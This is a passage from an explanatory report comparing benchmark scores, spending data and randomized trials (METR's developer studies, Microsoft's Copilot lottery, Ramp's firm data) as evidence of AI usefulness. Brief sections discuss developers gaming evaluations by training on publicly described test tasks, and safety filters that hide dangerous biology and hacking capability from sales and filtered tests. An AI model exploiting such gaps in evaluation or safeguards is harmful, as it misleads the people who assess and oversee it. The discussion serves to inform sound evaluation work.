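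Both kinds of evidence can be gamed. *How to game the METR plot* notes that one early METR result for tasks of two to four hours relied on only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and that a public paper describes the tasks. A developer could therefore have lengthened its model's horizon by training on such contests. The RLI keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, which makes it harder to game. Training for a type of work isn't always cheating, though. Harvey trained a later model, Tenet, on legal material, and it completed almost twice as many unseen tasks from Harvey's own benchmark as the model it started from. That improvement would benefit a law firm, but it isn't evidence of better general ability. In the market data, discounts, bundles and usage contests inflated seat and token counts in 2026. Because inflating both kinds of evidence would require quite different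 methods, a result that appears in both deserves more weight.

### Abilities that sales don't reveal

Spending can reveal only abilities that people are willing to sell and buy. In May 2026 METR published an early result for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then supplying only to selected organisations, so sales figures would have been almost useless for judging how capable it was.

The gap is most serious for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic block some requests about biology and hacking, so their customers can't buy much of what the models could do in those fields. If a new model were far better at designing pathogens and the filters worked, the improvement wouldn't change its sales. An evaluation can also miss the improvement if testers leave the filters on, because refusals then count as failures. GDPx scores with the filters on are a fair guide to what customers get,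 but testers need access without the filters to measure what the model can do.

AI developers also use their own models in ways that never produce a sale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. If that is right, this contribution may be the most important thing AI did in 2026, and it would barely show up in Ramp's data. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most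 of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### When better scores led to more buying

Coding agents are the clearest case of evaluations improving before spending rose. Claude Opus 4.5 reached its five-hour horizon at the end of 2025. The Decoder recounts that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and other experienced programmers noticed coding models crossing a threshold around the same time. Adoption among Ramp's customers had stalled that November but then began to climb again, and both Anthropic's revenue and the number of OpenAI Codex users grew rapidly in the first half of 2026.

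The order of events fits the idea that capability drove the buying but doesn't prove it. Businesses' spending on tokens had been growing fast throughout 2025, and both companies improved their coding products as well as their models. Nobody could have predicted the timing of the surge from METR's trend either, because horizons had been lengthening steadily for years. We would still expect steady progress to produce a sudden rise in buying if many firms have similar break-even success rates, like the one in the earlier $20 example.

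Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many RLI projects as Opus 4.8, yet in July 2026 Ramp's customers spent three and a half times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. Price and data rules were part of the reason, but the kind of work customers do probably mattered too. Engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and they have little use for a model that is better at animation and floor plans. The RLI result could therefore measure Fable 5's lead accurately and still predict its sales to programmers poorly.

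Epoch AI changed how its staff worked after a model met the standard for one small task. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The 65% average on the remaining tasks could rise considerably before Epoch hands another task to a model, because an employee has to fix the work until a model meets the full standard.

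## Controlled experiments and company results

A model that does well on realistic tasks may still fail to make its users more productive. Researchers can test whether it does by randomly choosing who gets an AI tool, or which tasks people may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the groups should be alike except in their access to the tool, so a clear difference in their work is probably due to the tool. Experiments can also test whether people keep and pay for the tools that help them, which anyone who treats renewals as evidence of usefulness has to assume.

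### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Programmers in one trial chose to use AI that slowed them down, the clearest known case of willing use without a measured benefit. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had contributed for an average of five years to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. METR paid them $150 an hour and used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

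The trial measured:

**change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1**

After adjustment for how hard the developers had expected each task to be, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

On tasks where METR allowed AI, the developers could still work without it, but screen recordings show that they used it on about 84% of those tasks. Many also kept using Cursor. Some said that working with AI took less effort, although Becker and colleagues found only unclear evidence that the developers were accepting slower work because it was easier. If they were, their choice was reasonable for them but not necessarily for an employer, who would be paying for the extra 19 minutes.

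The trial also shows that counting output can mislead. When allowed to use AI, the developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. A company that tracked lines of code would have recorded a large gain, even though the tool made its staff slower. Some of the extra code may have been useful, but the developers rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work.

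These results are weak evidence about today's tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon was less than half the length of the average task in the trial. The developers also knew their code unusually well, which left less for AI to add. The trial is still relevant because people who had used a tool for dozens of hours were wrong about whether it saved them time.

### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

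METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February 2026, it estimated that AI changed task times by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%) (METR, 2026). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

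All of this probably makes AI look less helpful than it was. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. If the developer submits all ten, the trial should find a saving of 27%. If the developer holds back the four that AI helps with most, the trial should find 5%. Losing the most enthusiastic developers has a similar effect.

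Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took, and some developers produced better-tested or better-documented code in one condition than the other. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part regardless of their opinion of AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say by how much.

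The refusals are good evidence that these developers strongly preferred working with AI. METR offered $50 an hour for work that developers chose themselves and might well have done anyway. Over 20 hours that comes to $1,000, with AI forbidden for about ten of them. Someone who refused only because of those ten hours must have valued having AI at $100 an hour or more. The value would be lower for anyone who was also put off by having to record every task.

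But a refusal isn't evidence of higher output, since the developers in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. That could describe a large saving of time or effort, or a skill that has become rusty. Better models make a large time saving more likely than it was in early 2025, but the refusals alone can't confirm it.

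METR is considering giving all developers the same fixed tasks, so that they can't hold any back, or running shorter trials at higher pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, although the no-AI group would be even harder to recruit. METR (2026) adds in its survey of technical workers that such trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because doing the same work without AI will take relatively more effort.

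### Copilot licences by lottery

Microsoft avoided this problem by running a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot before most people had access to it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received licences for at least six months, and Microsoft's software recorded how everyone spent their time, but not what they wrote.

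Having a licence reduced the time a worker spent on email by 1.3 hours a week on average, from a starting point of 11.7 hours. Many of the licence holders hardly used Copilot, so the researchers also estimated the saving for regular users, meaning people who used it in at least half the weeks:

**saving for regular users = average saving per licence / extra share of workers whom the licences turned into regular users**

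The estimate for regular users was 3.6 hours a week, which implies that the licences turned about 36% of workers into regular users (1.29 / 3.56). The estimate assumes that Copilot saved occasional users no time. If it saved them some, 3.6 hours is too high, but the 1.3-hour average still holds.

An average of 1.3 hours a week is about 15 minutes a working day, compared with the 26 minutes that British civil servants reported in their 2024 trial. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the civil servants counted all their work, not just email. Even 15 minutes a day would easily cover a $30 licence if workers used the time well.

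It is less clear that licence holders got more done. They replied to about as many email conversations as before, and the number of documents they completed didn't rise significantly. Regular users gained almost four hours a week of uninterrupted time, but Microsoft's records don't show how they used it. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people could change their own email habits right away, while changing meetings or responsibilities required their colleagues to change too. The median licence holder had only one close colleague with a licence. This explanation fits the productivity J-curve.

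Copilot's time savings also didn't appear where workers used it most. They used it most in Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and chat, yet the time they spent in meetings didn't change. They may have taken better notes or paid closer attention, but someone who saw only the usage logs would probably have guessed that Copilot saved the most time in meetings.

The average licence holder used Copilot in 41% of weeks, but firms' averages ranged from 6.3% to 75%. The firm people worked for explained about 26% of the variation in their use, while their own earlier work habits explained 12%. A firm that drops Copilot because few staff use it may therefore be reacting to its own lack of training or encouragement.

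### Coding agents at Microsoft

A more recent study has data on both retention and output, but its subjects chose whether to use AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, when the company was introducing Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It counted merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into a project.

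The researchers used engineers who had never tried either tool to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without AI. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain didn't clearly fade over the four months. When the researchers repeated the calculation as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, they found no effect, so the adopters' output probably wasn't already growing faster than the other engineers'. But a big project that started in January might have led an engineer both to try a new tool and to merge more code.

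Comparing the same engineer across different weeks gives larger but less reliable numbers. Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them. An engineer on holiday neither merges code nor uses an agent, so part of that gap would exist even if the agents were useless.

Colleagues' use of Copilot CLI was strongly associated with whether an engineer tried it, and may have influenced that choice. When more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager were using it, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as when none were, and the odds of continuing to use it were 66% higher. Engineers who had used GitHub's older AI tools were more likely to try the new one but less likely to stay with it, perhaps because the older tools already worked for them. Some of the people who stopped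 using it may therefore have found it useful, but no more useful than what they already had.

Engineers merged 11.4% more pull requests in weeks when they used Claude Code and 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI. Microsoft then cancelled most of the Claude Code licences. Copilot CLI's larger gain could justify that decision, but the two figures are hard to compare because Microsoft had given the tools to different divisions, whose engineers do different work. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. The cancellation isn't evidence that Claude Code didn't help, since engineers merged more pull requests when they used it.

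According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, some trials that randomly gave developers AI in their normal jobs found no significant change in merged pull requests, while others found a significant rise. Merged pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output, because one may be small or create work for someone else later. O'Reilly reports that the share of software builds (automated attempts to assemble and test a program) that succeed has fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low, and that less of the growing amount of code reaches users. If testing and review can't keep up, programmers can write code much faster without their company releasing much more of it.

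### Do companies that buy AI hire more?

If AI makes firms much more productive, their results should eventually improve. Ramp has published three comparisons of firms that buy a lot of AI with firms that buy little or none. All three share a basic weakness, which is that growing firms buy more of almost everything.

The most careful of these studies is about hiring. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched Ramp's payment records for 21,559 American firms to employment records that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The top third of adopters by AI spending per employee averaged about $34 per employee a month, and the rest averaged about $3.

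The researchers mainly compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that would adopt it later. They measured how much more headcount grew in the first group, a method called difference-in-differences. They also compared adopters with firms that never adopted AI, and the results depended heavily on which comparison group they used.

| Adopters | Extra headcount compared with later adopters | Extra headcount compared with firms that never adopted |
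|---|---|---|
| Light spenders | −0.6% (not significant) | 6.5% |
| Heavy spenders | 10.2% | 12.6% |

Firms that spend little on AI seem to gain 6.5% from it compared with firms that never adopted it, but nothing compared with firms that were about to adopt it. The 6.5% therefore reflects the kind of firm that buys AI, since adopters were already growing faster before they bought any.

The better comparison may not remove the same problem for heavy spenders. If it did, early and later adopters in that group should have grown at the same rate before the early ones adopted. Their growth differed significantly in three of the 11 months the researchers checked, and chance alone would usually produce at most one such month. Heavy spenders also averaged only 27 employees, so the 10.2% amounts to fewer than three people per firm.

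Venture capital is the most plausible rival explanation. A startup that has just raised money hires engineers for a year or two and buys coding agents for them. A similar startup that hasn't raised money yet does neither, so it appears in the data as a later adopter. About 34% of adopters had venture capital, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. In Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Kharazian writes that a company's funders predict its use of AI better than its sector does, but the study adjusts for sector and not for funding.

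The heavy spenders' extra headcount grew from about 2% after three months to 7% after six and 32% after 18. Kharazian and colleagues think this is because firms were gradually learning to use AI, but a startup spending its investors' money would also hire gradually. The effect was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software companies, and both explanations would predict that.

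Ramp could use its existing data to test the rival explanation by running the same calculation on a different purchase. If firms that suddenly spend a lot per employee on office furniture or travel also go on to hire 10% more people than firms that do so later, AI probably didn't cause the hiring. The study is evidence against the idea that heavy AI users were already cutting staff on a large scale, but it doesn't show that they became more productive. A firm with 10% more staff and 10% more output is no more productive than before.

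### Freelancers and revenue

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), by one of the hiring study's researchers, examines whether firms were replacing freelancers with AI. Of the firms that were buying work through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT appeared, more than half had stopped by mid-2025. Across all the firms in the data, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

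The study compares firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had used them little, before and after ChatGPT. Among the most reliant firms, the share of spending on freelancers fell by 15 percentage points more, and the share spent on AI rose by 0.8 points more. Stevens concludes that these firms spent an extra three cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work. For the next most reliant group the figure was 30 cents. (Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, so even the first figure is approximate.)

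Growth could produce much of this pattern without any replacement. Suppose a young firm spends $20,000 of its $100,000 budget on freelancers. Three years later its budget is $400,000 and it still spends $20,000 on them, so the freelance share has fallen by 15 points, from 20% to 5%. If the firm has also started buying AI, AI will seem to have replaced the freelancers. A share that began at 1% couldn't fall by more than one point. Stevens notes that the most reliant firms' freelance share was already significantly higher in late 2021 than in the months just before ChatGPT, so it may have been falling anyway. But growth can't be the whole explanation, because total spending on the marketplaces has been falling since the third quarter of 2024.

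The study also doesn't measure whether AI did the freelancers' work. Ramp describes the three cents as a 97% cost saving, which assumes that the firm got the same work. But in October 2025, just after Stevens's data end, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the Upwork projects in the Remote Labor Index to a client's standard. AI may have handled simpler jobs, and employees using AI may have taken over others, in which case the calculation should include their wages. Some firms probably stopped buying the work without replacing it.

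The boldest claim, in Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026), is also the least well supported. The report states that the top quarter of AI spenders more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while firms that bought no AI grew by 15%. Those figures equal growth of about 25% a year and 5% a year. Ramp adds that the two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT, but it doesn't say when it ranked the firms, or whether it used total AI spending or spending per employee.

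Those details could produce the whole result. For example, 100 firms of equal size might all end up spending 1% of their revenue on AI that does nothing for them, while 25 of them double their revenue over three years for other reasons. If Ramp then ranks the firms by total AI spending, those 25 make up the top quarter, and "the top AI spenders doubled their revenue" is true. Ranking firms by their AI spending per employee in 2023, before most of the growth, would avoid this, though not the problem of venture capital. Ramp's chief executive has also compared the top quarter of AI spenders with the bottom quarter, whose revenue had been flat since 2023 (Glyman, 2026).

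### Paying for finished work

Some suppliers of customer service software charge for each query their AI resolves, rather than per seat or per token. Intercom began doing this with its Fin agent in 2023, at 99 cents per resolution. These payments are closer to evidence of finished work, because the supplier earns nothing from a query its AI fails to resolve.

In the $20 example of the buyer's rule, the supplier charged $1 per attempt whether or not the system succeeded. Suppose it charges $1.43 per success instead:

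**net value = success rate × (value of the task − price per success) − checking cost − failure rate × repair cost**

At a 70% success rate, the buyer gains $7.20 per attempt and the supplier earns $1. At 30%, the buyer loses $2.63 and the supplier earns 43 cents. The supplier's revenue per attempt therefore reflects how well the system works, unlike revenue from tokens or seats.

The quality of that information depends on who decides what counts as a success. Intercom counted a query as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help, but some customers who leave have given up. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 queries and the supplier bills for 700 of them at 99 cents each, or $693. If 200 of those 700 customers gave up or phoned instead, the true success rate is 50% and each real resolution cost $1.39.

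A supplier paid per resolution gains from a loose definition of "resolved" and the buyer from a strict one, so neither is an ideal judge. A fairer method is to count how many customers come back with the same problem within a week, and to have people read a random sample of the conversations. Researchers have also used resolutions as a measure without tying payment to them. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which an AI assistant increased by 14% the rate at which one company's customer service staff resolved problems.

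Payment by result is also hard to extend to work such as legal advice, where a mistake may not surface for years. Many suppliers don't yet charge by usage either. According to TechInformed, seat-only billing is still the most common model among companies that charge separately for AI features in ordinary software. Products billed by usage account for 36% of that spending, up from 24% a year earlier. Customers billed this way generally pay for failed attempts too.

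### The economy as a whole

The available estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy are mostly forecasts. According to the Atlanta Fed (2026), American executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.25% over three years, or about 0.7% a year, and to reduce headcount by 1.2%. Their productivity forecast is higher than the 1.4% in the four-country survey as a whole, but well below Anthropic's transcript-based estimate.

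The Copilot trial suggests the executives' numbers are plausible. A saving of 1.3 hours is about 3% of a 40-hour week. If four in ten workers saved that much and spent it on equally valuable work, output per worker would rise by about 1.3%. The figure would be higher with today's tools, which can do far more than the Copilot of 2024, and lower if workers didn't use all the saved time productively.

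### A study that would settle more

Researchers have rarely measured both a tool's effect on output and whether its users then choose to pay for it. A study could measure them in two stages.

In the first stage, a lottery would give some teams licences for six months. Choosing whole teams would let colleagues change how they work together, which the Copilot trial mostly didn't allow. The researchers would measure output outside the AI product, for example by counting support cases that customers didn't reopen, or by having experts grade contracts without knowing which teams had AI. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed is:

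**people in each group = 16 × (typical difference in output between people / gain to detect)²**

If people's output typically differs by 30% and researchers want to detect a gain of 5%, each group needs 16 × (30/5)², or 576 people. Teammates tend to resemble one another, so an experiment that randomly assigns whole teams might need closer to 1,000.

In the second stage, the free licences would end and each team's manager would decide whether to pay for them from the team's budget. The researchers would set the price at random, perhaps at $20, $60 or $200 a month. This would give them price differences unrelated to quality, which Zhang and colleagues lacked in their OpenRouter study.

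Nobody can observe how much a single team gained, because the team can't work with and without the tool at the same time. But the researchers could estimate the average gain for each kind of work and compare it with the renewal rate.

| | Most teams renew | Most teams cancel |
|---|---|---|
| **Output rose** | Buyers recognise a useful tool | The price is too high, or managers can't see the gain |
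| **Output didn't rise** | Staff like the tool, or managers want to be seen using AI | Buyers recognise a tool that doesn't help |

If most kinds of work fell in the top left and bottom right, renewals would be a good guide to usefulness. METR's first trial is closest to the bottom left, although its developers didn't have to pay for Cursor.

By late 2026 many people would refuse to join a group that has to work without AI, as METR found. An experiment could instead give everyone AI and vary how much they can use. A company that plans to cap its engineers' AI spending could set the cap at $500 a month for a random half of its teams and $1,500 for the rest, then compare their work. This would show whether the extra $1,000 is worth paying, which is the decision many companies face, but not what AI is worth in total.

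Microsoft could start by comparing how much time workers at each firm saved in its Copilot trial with whether the firm later renewed or bought more seats. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), explains that the trial was possible because licences were scarce. Microsoft knows the time savings at each of the 66 firms and presumably has the purchase records. With so few firms, the comparison would reveal only a strong relationship, but nobody has published it.
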